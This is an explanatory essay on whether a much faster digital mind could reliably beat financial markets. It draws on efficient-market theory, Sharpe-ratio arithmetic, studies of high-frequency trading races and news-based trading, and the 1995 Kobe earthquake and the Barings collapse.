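# Could a Much Faster Digital Mind Reliably Beat Financial Markets?

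## What beating the market means and what a faster mind would add

In a financial market, traders' bids and offers set the price of a share, a bond or a barrel of oil. Anyone can buy a broad slice of the stock market through an index fund and earn what the market as a whole earns. Beating the market means earning more, after costs, than a passive holding with the same risk. Many clever people work at this full time, and most fail. The economist John Cochrane, reviewing the evidence in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, concludes that professional fund managers as a group do no better than an unmanaged, diversified fund.

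Suppose a digital mind did the same thinking as a capable human in a tiny fraction of the time. Some people expect it to outtrade humans almost by definition, because it would read every company filing, court ruling and shipping notice as it came out and finish the analysis before a human rival had opened the document. Others point out that prices move because of things like earthquakes, wars and the shopping habits of millions of people, and that thinking harder will not reveal an event that has left no trace yet. Both sides have a point, and which is right seems to depend heavily on the kind of trade they have in mind.

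### How information gets into a price

*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains how prices absorb knowledge. In its example, an uncle buys Nintendo stock at $14.81 because he enjoys Super Mario, but whoever sold it to him has also heard of the game, so knowing about it gives him no advantage. If nobody in finance had heard of Super Mario and the share cost a dollar, a hedge fund that found out would rush to buy, and its buying would push the price up until the knowledge could earn no more. A piece of knowledge therefore yields a finite amount of money, and a trader who has the same insight a day later is too late to profit from it.

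Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called the end state of this process an efficient market, one whose prices always "fully reflect" available information. The efficient-market hypothesis is the claim that real markets come close to this. Prices in an efficient market can still be badly wrong, and the market can still crash, as long as nobody could have known beforehand which way the prices were wrong. If traders knew today that a share would rise tomorrow, they would buy it now and push the price up today, so only information that nobody had today could move the price tomorrow.

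Two decades later, in *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, Fama (1991) called the strict version "surely false" because gathering information and trading on it both cost money. He preferred a weaker version, which he credits to Michael Jensen, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on any more of it would cost more than it brings in. He also reviewed early studies, which found that past prices predicted less than 1% of the variance of individual stocks' returns over days, weeks or months. He discusses a 1986 study by Kenneth French and Richard Roll, who estimated that pricing errors which later reversed made up at most about 12% of the daily variance of the average New York stock's returns, and about 4% after a correction for the gap between buying and selling prices. They attributed the larger price movements during trading hours than over weekends to the flow of information.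 These findings are decent evidence for the second camp, at least for a mind that has only past prices to work with.

### Why somebody has to earn a profit

If prices already contained everything worth knowing, no one would have a reason to pay for research. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) uses this problem to prove that perfect efficiency cannot last.

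In their model the return on a risky asset, u, has two parts:

u = θ + ε

Any trader can pay a cost c to learn θ, but nobody can pay to learn ε in advance. Traders who have paid buy when θ is high, which pushes the price up. Traders who have not paid see only the price and try to infer θ from it. They succeed only partly, because random changes in the asset's supply (noise) also move the price, and these traders cannot tell the two causes apart.

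Without noise, the market has no equilibrium. The price would fully reveal θ, so each informed trader could stop paying c for information and do just as well. Once they had all stopped, the price would reveal nothing, and buying information would become profitable again. Noise makes an equilibrium possible, in which informed traders earn just enough extra to cover the cost of their information.

The algebra gives an exact figure for how much stays hidden. Write a for the traders' aversion to risk and n for the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. Then, when some traders pay for information and others do not, the share of θ's variance that the price fails to reveal is

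(e^(2ac) − 1) / n

If half of the asset's variance is learnable, so that n = 1, and ac is 0.05, the price leaves out about 10.5% of what research could uncover. Halving the cost of research reduces that share to about 5%. Adding noise doesn't change it, because more traders then buy information, which exactly offsets the noise.

Fast, cheap thought lowers the model's c, or at least the part of c that consists of paying people to read and reason. A newcomer who learned θ for almost nothing, and traded too little to move the price, would earn a repeatable profit roughly equal to what each informed rival spends on research. That profit is limited, and it would shrink if everyone had the same cheap thought, because prices would move closer to θ.

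In the model, ε is unobservable. In real markets, some of what human traders treat as unknowable could be worked out if anyone had the time, and for a much faster mind that portion would move from ε to θ. The rest depends on facts that nobody has measured or that do not exist yet. Much of the disagreement about fast minds and markets is about how large these two portions are, which the model does not specify.

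### Making "reliably" exact

A trader who doubled his money last year may have been skilled, lucky or reckless. Finance uses three terms to distinguish these. An excess return is a return minus the return on a comparison, such as cash or a passive investment with the same risk. Factor exposure is the part of a return that comes from holding the market or a common style of stock, such as fast-growing companies. Alpha is the return left after subtracting factor exposure, and it is the usual measure of skill.

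Suppose cash pays 4%, the stock market returns 14%, and a fund whose value swings one and a half times as much as the market returns 21%. The fund's return above cash is 17 percentage points. Its market exposure accounts for 15 of those points, which anyone could have earned by borrowing to hold one and a half times as much of the index. The remaining 2 points are alpha. In a year when the market fell, the same exposure would have magnified the loss.

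Alpha is hard to measure because judging whether a return was too high requires a model of what return the risk deserved. A surprising result may mean that the market was wrong or that the model was, which Fama calls the joint-hypothesis problem. An apparent alpha can therefore be compensation for a risk that the model left out. Fama suspects that this problem will always prevent people from saying exactly how efficient markets are.

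Even a true alpha varies from year to year. The Sharpe ratio compares an average return with how much it varies, usually by dividing the average yearly return above cash by its standard deviation. The same calculation can measure how dependably a trader beats the market if it uses the return above a passive holding of the same risk. An alpha that averages 2% a year with a standard deviation of 4% has a ratio of 0.5.

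From there "reliably" becomes a calculation. Let the yearly excess return follow a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ, and let the years be independent. Over T years the averages add up to μT, while the standard deviation grows only to σ√T, because good and bad years partly cancel. The chance that the total is above zero is therefore Φ(μT / σ√T), or

Φ(S√T)

where S is the Sharpe ratio of the excess return and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

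| Sharpe ratio of the excess return | Chance of being ahead after a month | After a year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 69% | 94% |
| 1 | 61% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 72% | 98% | over 99.99% |

A trader with a ratio of 0.5 is good, but still loses to the market in nearly one year out of three. The trader would also need about sixteen years of results for S√T to reach 2, the customary threshold for ruling out luck. With a ratio of 2, losing years are rare, though more than a quarter of months are still losing ones. When people call a trader "dependable", they probably mean a ratio near the one in the bottom row.

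The formula makes some strategies look safer than they are. Real returns include more extreme losses than a normal distribution allows, and a strategy that earns a little every month and fails catastrophically once a decade will show a high ratio for nine years. Leverage, meaning positions larger than one's own capital, makes this problem worse. It multiplies gains and fluctuations equally, so S doesn't change, but it can turn a bad month into bankruptcy, which leaves no capital to benefit from the long-run odds.

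### What speed is, and what it leaves alone

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a mind whose only advantage is speed. An emulated human brain running at 10,000 times the biological rate could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. It would see a falling teacup drift towards the carpet for hours. At a million times the biological rate, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage.

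Bostrom distinguished a faster mind from two other ways of exceeding human intelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, describes these as many smaller intellects cooperating and a single intellect that is better in kind, able to do things no human can do in practice. The distinction matters for markets because people who predict vast trading profits for a superintelligence usually have the better-in-kind sort in mind. A mind that is only faster does more thinking per second, but it would still fail, though sooner, at a problem that a bright analyst couldn't solve in a century.

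A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would experience a six-and-a-half-hour session of the New York Stock Exchange as more than seven years, which it could spend reading company filings and news. But thinking faster would not produce new sales figures. Companies report their earnings once a quarter, so the mind would wait about 2,500 subjective years between reports.

Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) examines this mismatch in general terms. Sandberg writes that computation could still become much faster, since present chips switch about 100,000 times more slowly than ordinary matter permits. Communication can hardly get any faster, because signals in optical fibre already travel at about 70% of the speed of light. Sensing is also limited, because shorter measurements collect less signal relative to random variation. A shop that sells about 100 coats a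 day has a chance error of roughly 10% in its daily count and more than 30% in its hourly count, so counting more often does not reveal demand any sooner. Sandberg concludes that in a world of fast computation, the slow arrival of information would usually limit the pace of decisions more than thinking time would, although one could still gamble by deciding before the facts are in.

On his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, criticizes what he calls "thinkism", the belief that thinking smartly enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it. He argues that no amount of thinking about the existing literature on cancer or nuclear fusion would replace the missing experiments. The parallel with markets is imperfect because a scientist needs the right answer, while a trader needs only a somewhat better answer than the one already in the price, and existing documents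 may well contain that.

### How much could a superior mind earn?

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the stock market as an example of something smarter than any individual human, though only within the narrow domain of short-term prices. They argue that anyone who knew substantially better than the market most of the time could get enormously rich very quickly. Since nobody does so across the board, they conclude that almost nobody knows better about most stocks. They allow for exceptions, such as Warren Buffett, who made twelve billion dollars in six years from Bank of America, and some friends of theirs who foresaw how the COVID lockdowns would affect share prices.

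This is an inference about the minds that have traded so far. Yudkowsky and Soares treat efficiency as relative. Alice is efficient relative to Bob if Bob cannot predict any of the ways in which Alice is mistaken. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen is efficient relative to nearly every human player but not relative to the chess program Stockfish. Similarly, a stronger mind might see many mistakes in a market that no person can outguess. Such a mind would not necessarily know everything. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* gives the example of aliens with millennia of extra science, who still could not state exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains. Humans would be unable to say whether the aliens' guess was too high or too low.

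Some writers on LessWrong, a forum where superintelligence is often discussed, go much further. One treats it as common knowledge there that a sufficiently good superintelligence could have earned far more than 20% a year between 2010 and 2020 by trading one large company's stock, and adds that this would probably be true even if all its information were at least a year old. The writer gives no argument for this.

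The first half is less far-fetched than it sounds. If a stock moves 1% up or down on an average day, a trader who bets on its direction every day and is right 54% of the time gains an average of 0.08% a day. That is about 20% over the 252 trading days of a year, with a Sharpe ratio near 1. A forecast that good explains less than 0.5% of the variance of daily returns, so the finding that the predictable part is below 1% does not, on its own, rule out such profits.

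Trading costs come much closer to doing so. A trader who reverses his bets every other day trades, on average, an amount equal to his whole position each day. A cost of 0.05% of the value traded would take more than half of the gain, and 0.08% would take all of it. This fits Jensen's weaker version of efficiency, in which some predictability can survive in prices because removing it would cost traders more than they would earn.

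The further claim about year-old information is much harder to believe. The trader would not know about any product launch, lawsuit or interest rate change from the preceding twelve months, while rivals would already have traded on all of them. Any remaining profit would have to come from slow patterns that those rivals had overlooked. Both halves of the claim also depend mostly on the mind being "sufficiently good". That describes a mind of higher quality, so it doesn't follow that a fast but otherwise human mind would get the same result.

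Others on the forum answer that opportunities run out. Suppose a machine works out that a drug company's share, now at $10, will be worth $20 once the results of a clinical trial appear. Only so many people will sell at prices between $10 and $20, and the machine's own orders use up those offers. Someone who thought large profits were possible replied that the machine could then do the same with the next company, and the next, until it accounted for a large part of all trading. This is partly persuasive, because a human fund runs out of analysts long before it runs out of companies. But it assumes that mispriced companies are plentiful and that no competitor owns a similar machine. A strategy's capacity, the amount of money it can absorb before its own trades erase the profit, limits the winnings even when the forecasts are excellent.

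### Forecasting, interpreting and reacting

Dividing the work of trading on a shock into parts makes much of this argument easier to follow. A shock is an event that moves prices and was not already reflected in them, such as an earthquake that damages a cluster of semiconductor plants.

A trader can forecast a shock and take a position before it happens only if some evidence exists in advance. The approach of a war produces speeches, photographs and supply orders, and a mind with centuries of reading time might piece them together before anyone else. An earthquake may give no warning that present instruments can detect. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that tiny uncertainties in chaotic systems grow until no mind could predict what happens next. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts this limit but replies that it would not stop a superintelligence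 from outsmarting people. The reply is more relevant to a trader because rivals face the same chaos.

Once the earthquake has happened, it is public knowledge, but traders still have to work out what it means for prices. They need to know which plants have stopped, who buys from them, how many weeks of stock those customers hold, which insurers will pay, and whether the central bank will react. The text and numbers they need already exist, so the main limit is how fast they can read and reason. This seems to be the kind of work that best suits a faster mind. Sandberg, borrowing from Bostrom, values a discovery by how much it is worth to have the information earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. A mind that understood the damage at noon, when everybody else would understand it by three o'clock, would have three hours in which to trade. But a quick answer can be wrong. Prices also depend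 on what other traders will make of the same news, and a capable person with a year to think may still misjudge that.

Reacting is a different task that takes hardly any thought. The trader's order has to reach the exchange before others withdraw their old prices, and a rule as crude as "strong tremor, sell" may be enough. Sandberg notes that finance can become winner-take-all when one participant reacts faster than the rest. A human takes roughly a fifth of a second to respond to something on a screen, so a mind running 10,000 times faster would take about 20 microseconds. But its rivals would be the simple programs that trading firms already run against one another on that timescale.

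## Microsecond trading races: what speed alone earns

Trading firms race one another using simple programs that profit from prices that are out of date for a tiny fraction of a second. Traders call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message arrives or a machine responds. These races are about as close as finance gets to a test of speed alone, because everyone in them has seen the same news and wants to make the same trade, and the first message to arrive wins.

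### How a race runs

An exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell each share. Many come from market makers, firms that quote both a buying and a selling price all day and profit from the difference. Suppose a market maker in New York is offering shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for $500.00. Contracts on the future value of the same index trade in Chicago.

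The Chicago price jumps by a hundredth of a percent. A fund share is now worth $500.05, but the New York offer is still $500.00 because news of the jump takes about four milliseconds to get there. When it arrives, the market maker's computer sends a message to cancel the offer, while rival computers send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange processes these messages one at a time. If it processes a rival's order before the cancellation, the rival makes five cents a share and the market maker loses the same amount. Otherwise, nobody gains anything.

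When a market maker races four equally fast firms, it avoids a loss only one time in five. Market makers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover these losses, so ordinary investors end up paying for the races.

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, trace the profit to the rules of the exchange. Because the exchange handles messages one by one, some firm's message must go first, even when the information is public and everybody understands it at once. There would be a profit from being first even if every firm owned identical machines. In most theories of trading, by contrast, people profit by knowing something that others don't.

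### Two pounds a race

For a long time nobody could say how much money was at stake, because ordinary market data leave out the losers' failed attempts, such as orders that find nothing left to buy and cancellations that arrive too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses data that include them. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion in all, including the exchange's replies to failed attempts.

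The researchers counted a race when at least two participants competed for the same stock at the same price, with at least one succeeding and at least one failing. Their messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been responding to the first. The limit was the exchange's processing time for a message, typically about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), plus the fastest reaction the researchers saw from any trader, 29 microseconds.

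The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the losing message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. A typical stock's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of the trading volume.

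The average prize was about £2, or just over half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move). In about a fifth of races, the winner's trade was losing money one second later. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and more than 80% of the losses, so even the fastest firms regularly lost to one another.

Aquilina and colleagues put the total at about £60 million a year for British shares. Extending the relationship to the world's stock markets gives about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how long a race may last. This is a large extrapolation from nine weeks in one country, and it leaves out futures, currencies, government bonds and options, where similar races take place. It is still the best available guide to what a machine could earn by winning every race. A mind that won every race for British shares would earn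 about what a middling hedge fund might earn in a good year, and winning by a wider margin would not earn it more.

### Faster rivals, same prize

Budish, Cramton and Shim found that competition did little to reduce the profit from each opportunity in the trade between Chicago futures and the New York fund. The typical gap between the two prices lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit per opportunity stayed near 0.08 index points, or about $4 on a standard futures contract. How often opportunities arose depended mainly on market volatility. The researchers valued this one trade at roughly $75 million a year.

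The race for speed changed which firms won and how much they spent to compete, but the total profit available stayed about the same. Firms paid for microwave towers, undersea cables and space on the rooftops of exchanges. For a time, some paid to receive a consumer survey two seconds before the public. A new entrant with much faster equipment could capture much of the existing profit, but it could not increase the total, which depends on how often and how far prices jump.

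### Two hours of waiting, ten seconds of thought

Signals between Chicago and New York already travel at close to the speed of light. A message and its answer take about 8.1 milliseconds over the fastest links. For a mind running a million times faster than a human, that is

0.0081 seconds × 1,000,000 = 8,100 seconds

or two hours and fifteen minutes of its own time. It could fill those hours with any amount of analysis, but it would not know what had happened at the other end. Putting a copy of the mind in each city would let each copy respond to local prices at once, but the two copies would have to wait just as long to hear from each other. Trading firms already keep machines at both ends.

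Within a single race, ten microseconds would feel like ten seconds to the million-fold mind, long enough for a person to notice that a price is out of date and decide to buy. But that decision needs no thought. A circuit can compare two numbers and send a prepared order, and firms have been moving their trading rules from software into such circuits for years. Aquilina and colleagues note that traders now measure parts of the race in nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A hundred nanoseconds would feel like a tenth of a second to the same mind, which is less time than a person needs to react to anything.

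In microsecond races, a machine's distance from the exchange matters more than its intelligence. Light takes ten microseconds to travel three kilometres, so a machine a few streets away would lose to a less intelligent one in the same building as the exchange.

The volume of messages is a further difficulty. *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (Basar, 2026) reports that the New York Stock Exchange has processed more than a trillion messages in a day three times. Spread evenly over a six-and-a-half-hour session, a trillion messages is more than 40 million a second. The million-fold mind would see over 40 of them in each second of its own time, far too many to consider one by one. It would need simple programs to monitor them, as human traders do.

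A faster mind could, however, write better trading programs. Dhar (2014), in *Speed—the only HFT advantage?*, argues that the fast firms owe much of their success to the patterns they find in market data. His own program, which looked for short-term patterns, averaged one losing day a month until a change in American trading rules wiped out its advantage. This is one trader's account of his own record, but it fits how the fast firms work, where people devise the strategies beforehand and machines carry them out. A faster mind would find such patterns sooner and recover faster when a rule change made them useless.

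### Exchanges that take the prize away

Since the profit comes from the exchange's rules, the exchange can remove it by changing them. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders over a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and then matches them together at one price.

In the earlier example, the market maker would have until the end of the interval to withdraw the offer at $500.00. If the offer stayed, the five firms would have to outbid one another instead of winning by being early. Their bids would push the price up towards $500.05, and the seller would receive most of the five cents. Speed would matter only for news that arrived in the last moments of an interval. A firm 100 microseconds ahead of its rivals would benefit during only a thousandth of each tenth of a second.

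Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. The saving is modest for an investor, since the races add about half a basis point (0.005%) to the cost of a trade, or roughly £50 on £1 million. Some exchanges have tried or proposed a milder remedy, the speed bump, which briefly delays incoming orders so that market makers can correct their prices first. Investors' Exchange in the United States and the London Metal Exchange are among those that have proposed one, but regulators have not broadly agreed on whether such rules are a good idea.

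Batch auctions would protect humans from a fast circuit, but they might not protect them from a much faster mind. A tenth of a second is more than a day to a mind running a million times faster than a person. If an announcement came out at the start of the interval, that mind could study it at length before the auction, while its human rivals would not yet have finished reading the first word. Batch auctions remove the reward for reacting first, but the remaining reward for being first to understand the news might well be larger.

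### How dependable the money is

The best-known evidence for dependable profits from fast trading comes from Virtu Financial, an American high-frequency trading firm. When it prepared to list its shares in 2014, it reported a single losing day in 1,238 days of trading. The record is striking even though it counts trading income before salaries and comes from a firm that was trying to attract investors.

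The firm did not get there by being right nearly every time. Its chief executive said that about 51% to 52% of its trades made money, a figure that Aquilina and colleagues quote. Suppose each trade wins or loses the same amount, independently of the others, and wins 51% of the time. After N trades in a day, the chance of being ahead is roughly

Φ(0.02 × √N)

With 1,000 trades a day, the firm would lose money on about a quarter of days. With 25,000, it would lose money on about one day in 1,250, close to the one in 1,238 that Virtu reported. Virtu's figure corresponds to a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 50, in a business where 2 is excellent. Real trades are not this independent of one another, but the calculation shows how a firm can win only slightly more than half its trades and still be almost certain to make money each day.

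The hit rate also suggests that races were only part of Virtu's business. In London the winner avoided a loss in about four races in five, so a firm that made its money mainly by winning races should have been right far more than 52% of the time. Much of Virtu's income presumably came from ordinary market making, where speed mostly helps a firm avoid trading at an outdated price.

Newer figures are much larger, but harder to attribute to speed. Jane Street, a New York firm that makes markets in shares, funds and bonds, took in $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025 with only 3,500 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). That was 11% more than the nearest bank, JPMorgan Chase, and about eight times the estimated worldwide prize for stock-market races. Some of it came from the rising value of stakes in private companies.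 The firm hasn't published how much speed, modelling and capital each contributed. But winning races can't account for most of the total unless the races in other markets are worth many times as much as those in shares.

Jane Street's loss in July 2026 showed how different these sources of income are. The firm lost about $15 billion that month, its first losing month in about a decade, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). A source in that article blames part of the loss on the firm's investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI companies, and on wrong-way bets in Asian shares. Two sources in *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness* (Sen, 2026) tie the whole loss to the hedge fund. On either account, the firm lost the money on positions held for far longer than a microsecond.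 *华尔街顶级做市商为何踩中AI投资巨雷？* (金融界, 2026), an article from a Chinese financial news site, adds that Jane Street had told lenders it was moving towards hedge-fund-style bets, which are held longer and tie up more capital.

One month's loss was about three times what all the world's stock-market races are thought to pay in a year. Meanwhile, a partner wrote in an internal note that the firm's short-horizon trading "seems more profitable than ever", and revenue for the year was still above $40 billion. Short-horizon trading looks about as dependable as its defenders claim, but it can absorb only a limited amount of money, and a firm that has reached that limit has to put the rest somewhere riskier.

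### The slower race to read

Races to trade on written news last much longer than races to trade on numbers, and faster thinking can help more in them. In *Front‐Page News*, Fedyk (2024) measured how long prices take to absorb news that every professional can see. The study relies on how the Bloomberg terminal, which hundreds of thousands of finance professionals use to follow the markets, displays news. Up to three stories stay pinned at the top while the rest scroll away beneath them.

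*Front Page News* (Fedyk, 2017), an earlier draft, describes the quirk in detail. When editors mark a story as being of secondary importance, it gets a pinned place only if one is free when it comes out. Two equally important stories can therefore end up in very different positions for reasons unrelated to their content. Fedyk collected 4,887 of these secondary stories and also showed headlines to 150 finance professionals, who could not tell which ones had been pinned.

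In the first ten minutes, the pinned stories brought 240% more trading and 176% larger price movements than the others. Prices fully absorbed them within an hour, but took more than two days to absorb equally important stories lower on the screen. All the stories were public, and the delay came from people not looking at them rather than from waiting for a signal to arrive from Chicago.

A mind that read everything immediately would easily be early here, but earning money from that is harder. In the 2017 draft, shares in pinned stories had moved 34 basis points further than shares in unpinned ones after two days, and 8 basis points further after fifteen days, though these long-run figures are statistically weak. A trader who arrived two days late could therefore have hoped to gain about 26 basis points as the unpinned shares caught up. If buying and selling each cost 10 basis points, only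 6 would be left, assuming the trader always guessed the direction correctly. Someone who read the story immediately could have gained more, but would have had to work out from the text alone which way the price should move and how far.

Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, come closer to showing what someone who read everything could earn. They used a language model to turn each of 6.7 million Reuters articles on individual companies, published between 1996 and 2022, into a list of 4,096 numbers representing its meaning. They averaged these lists for each company and month, then subtracted the part predictable from the company's known characteristics, such as its size, debts and industry. They call the remainder "pure news". They then fitted a statistical model to earlier months to find which kinds of pure news came before rises and falls in share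 prices, and used it to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against in the following month.

Before trading costs, the resulting portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1. Among large companies only, which are easier to trade in quantity, the ratio was 1.4. By the formula for dependability, a trader with that ratio loses money in about one year out of twelve. Costs matter too, because the portfolio replaced about three quarters of its holdings each month. The best result after costs came from averaging six months of news, which reduced trading.

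This is good evidence that markets leave profits to be made from public information, but weaker evidence that speed helps. The method used each month's articles only at the end of the month, so reading them in a second or in three weeks would have produced the same trades. Waiting another month halved the predictive power, but some of it lasted a year and a half. The number of companies covered mattered far more. When Didisheim and colleagues ran the method on random sets of 300 companies, the average Sharpe ratio dropped to 0.5.

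Faster thinking does let a single reader cover more material. The collection averages about a thousand articles per trading day. At three minutes each, one person would need about 49 hours to read a day's articles, while a mind running 10,000 times faster would need 18 seconds. But a hedge fund can hire more readers, and an ordinary language model can already read all the articles.

The backtest (a trial of the strategy on past prices) also makes the language model look a little better than it is. The main model dates from 2024, so its training text might have contained hints of what happened after the decisions it was tested on. Didisheim and colleagues repeated the test with models trained only on text from before each decision. The results were weaker, though still better than any of the 132 known stock-picking patterns they used for comparison. The main model also had an advantage because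 nobody else in those markets had a similar one. The backtest is therefore a fair guide to how a single faster mind would do among humans, but a poor guide to a market in which every large fund has its own language model.

The reader still had to learn how investors misjudge what they read. In this test, investors were slow to take in bad news and dense figures, and they overreacted to vaguely worded warnings. The procedure learned these tendencies from past returns, starting with 24 months of them. A faster mind might learn more from the same history, but it could not get the next month's returns any sooner.

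## The Kobe earthquake and the fall of Barings: a shock nobody could forecast

A fast reader can profit from news only after it appears, and no news warned of the earthquake that struck the Japanese port of Kobe on 17 January 1995. At the time, Nick Leeson, who ran the Singapore futures office of the London bank Barings, had a huge secret bet on Japanese share prices staying steady. Barings, which was more than 230 years old, collapsed six weeks after the earthquake.

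### A bet on calm

Barings allowed Leeson to trade for clients and to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Both listed futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of large Japanese companies. The price of these contracts rises and falls with the index. Buying them on the cheaper exchange and selling them on the other carried little risk, because a fall in the index would cost about as much on the contracts bought as it earned on the contracts sold.

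Leeson also sold options, which Barings had not authorised, and hid them in an account numbered 88888. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy at a fixed price, known as the strike, and a put option gives the right to sell at it. Leeson sold calls and puts in pairs with the same strike, a combination that traders call a straddle. If the buyer paid a premium P for the pair, the strike was K and the index stood at S when the options expired, Leeson's profit in index points was

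P − |S − K|

Suppose the strike was 19,000 and the premium 1,000. Leeson would keep the full 1,000 if the index finished at 19,000, break even at 18,000 or 20,000, and lose 1,000 at 17,000. *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the collapse, puts most of his strikes between 18,500 and 20,000, and the index had been trading comfortably inside that range. By the start of 1995 he had sold 37,925 calls and 32,967 puts, according to *Derivatives Debacles* (Kuprianov, 1995).

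Managers in London believed that Leeson had made £28.5 million in 1994. The Board of Banking Supervision's official inquiry, published as *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), found that he had actually lost £185 million. His hidden losses had reached £208 million before the earthquake.

### The earthquake and the doubling

The earthquake struck at 5:46 on a Tuesday morning, about three hours before the Tokyo exchange opened, and killed more than 5,000 people. The Nikkei stood at about 19,350 that day and lost only 2% or 3% by the end of the week. The following Monday, which Time called the blackest trading day in nearly four years, it fell 1,054 points, or 5.6%. It closed at 17,785, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

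The Independent's *Quake hits the Nikkei* attributed the delay to damage estimates that had risen almost daily. Investors had thought the disaster was having little effect on the market, and then they panicked. One business leader said repairs could cost more than ¥40 trillion, about a tenth of Japan's yearly output. Most other estimates at the time were lower.

Leeson's options lost £68 million in those first days. Selling Nikkei futures would have protected them against a further fall, but he bought futures instead. He bought 10,814 contracts on the Friday after the earthquake, held 27,158 a week later, and had more than 60,000 by 22 February. He may have thought the market had overreacted, or hoped to push it back up himself. Each contract gained or lost ¥500 for every point on the index, so by the end a 1,000-point fall would have cost him about ¥30 billion, or £190 million, on the futures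 alone.

Brown and Steenbeek, in *Doubling*, tested whether Leeson was raising his stakes to win back losses. They found that in the months when he was most active, trading in Singapore's Nikkei futures rose clearly after days when his positions would have lost money. The link was not significant in the months before, and it was much weaker after he had gone. Records of his own trades from late January show that his position grew as his losses grew, and that he made a few modest sales when he was ahead.

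Doubling is appealing because a single win recovers all the earlier losses. Someone with £1,023 who bets £1 on a fair coin, and doubles the stake after each loss until he wins, will end up £1 ahead in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. In the remaining case he loses all £1,023. Until that happens he appears to be good at making money steadily and at low risk, which is why Brown and Steenbeek consider such traders dangerous to their employers.

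For a while it looked as if Leeson might recover his losses. By 6 February the Nikkei had regained more than 1,000 points, and his total loss was down to £253 million. Then every market he had bet on turned against him. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) notes that most of the year's net losses came in the last two weeks of February, and a quarter of the eventual gross loss on a single day. The total reached £827 million, more than double the bank's capital, and £927 million once the exchanges had closed out his positions.

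Barings could probably have survived the losses that came from the earthquake itself. The options lost £68 million in the first days, only about 8% of the final £827 million loss. Brown and Steenbeek report that stopping Leeson at the end of January, two weeks after the earthquake, would have limited the loss to about a quarter of its final size, which the bank could probably have absorbed. *How to lose money in derivatives*, by Lleo and Ziemba, therefore seems too generous to Leeson in calling the earthquake the bad scenario that bankrupted Barings.

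### A second earthquake, with a second shock

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 was far stronger. It struck at 2:46 on a Friday afternoon, shortly before the Tokyo market closed. Nikkei's *A day in Tokyo Market* describes a fall of more than 100 points in just over ten minutes. The index dropped 6.2% on Monday and another 10.55% on Tuesday, after news of abnormal radiation from the damaged nuclear plant at Fukushima.

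Kawaguchi (2011) points out in *What investors have learned from the major earthquake* that the index fell by similar amounts on the two Mondays, 5.6% in 1995 and 6.2% in 2011. At its lowest point, it was down 8.3% in 1995 and 16.8% in 2011. Yet sixteen trading days after each earthquake, it was about 5% below where it had started. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they show that knowing about the earthquake was only part of the problem. A trader in 2011 also had to judge what would happen at a nuclear plant and when frightened investors had sold too much.

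### Why nobody can name the week

Seismologists know which faults are dangerous and roughly how often they break, but not when the next break will come. An earthquake begins when a small patch of a fault slips, and it becomes large only if the slip keeps spreading. Whether it spreads depends on stress and friction along many kilometres of rock, which nobody can measure in detail. The Kobe rupture started almost 18 kilometres down, deeper than anyone has drilled.

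The best-known attempt to forecast when an earthquake would happen was at Parkfield, on California's San Andreas fault, where moderate earthquakes had recurred about every 22 years. In 1985 the US Geological Survey gave a 95% chance of another by early 1993, and scientists installed a dense network of instruments in the area. The earthquake came in September 2004, and the instruments recorded no clear warning.

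Probabilistic forecasts do better. Japan's government publishes one for a great earthquake in the Nankai Trough, off the country's Pacific coast. In early 2025 its experts put the chance at about 80% within thirty years. That September they replaced the figure with two ranges, 60% to more than 90% under one model and 20% to 50% under another. The gap suggests that even the long-run probability is hard to estimate.

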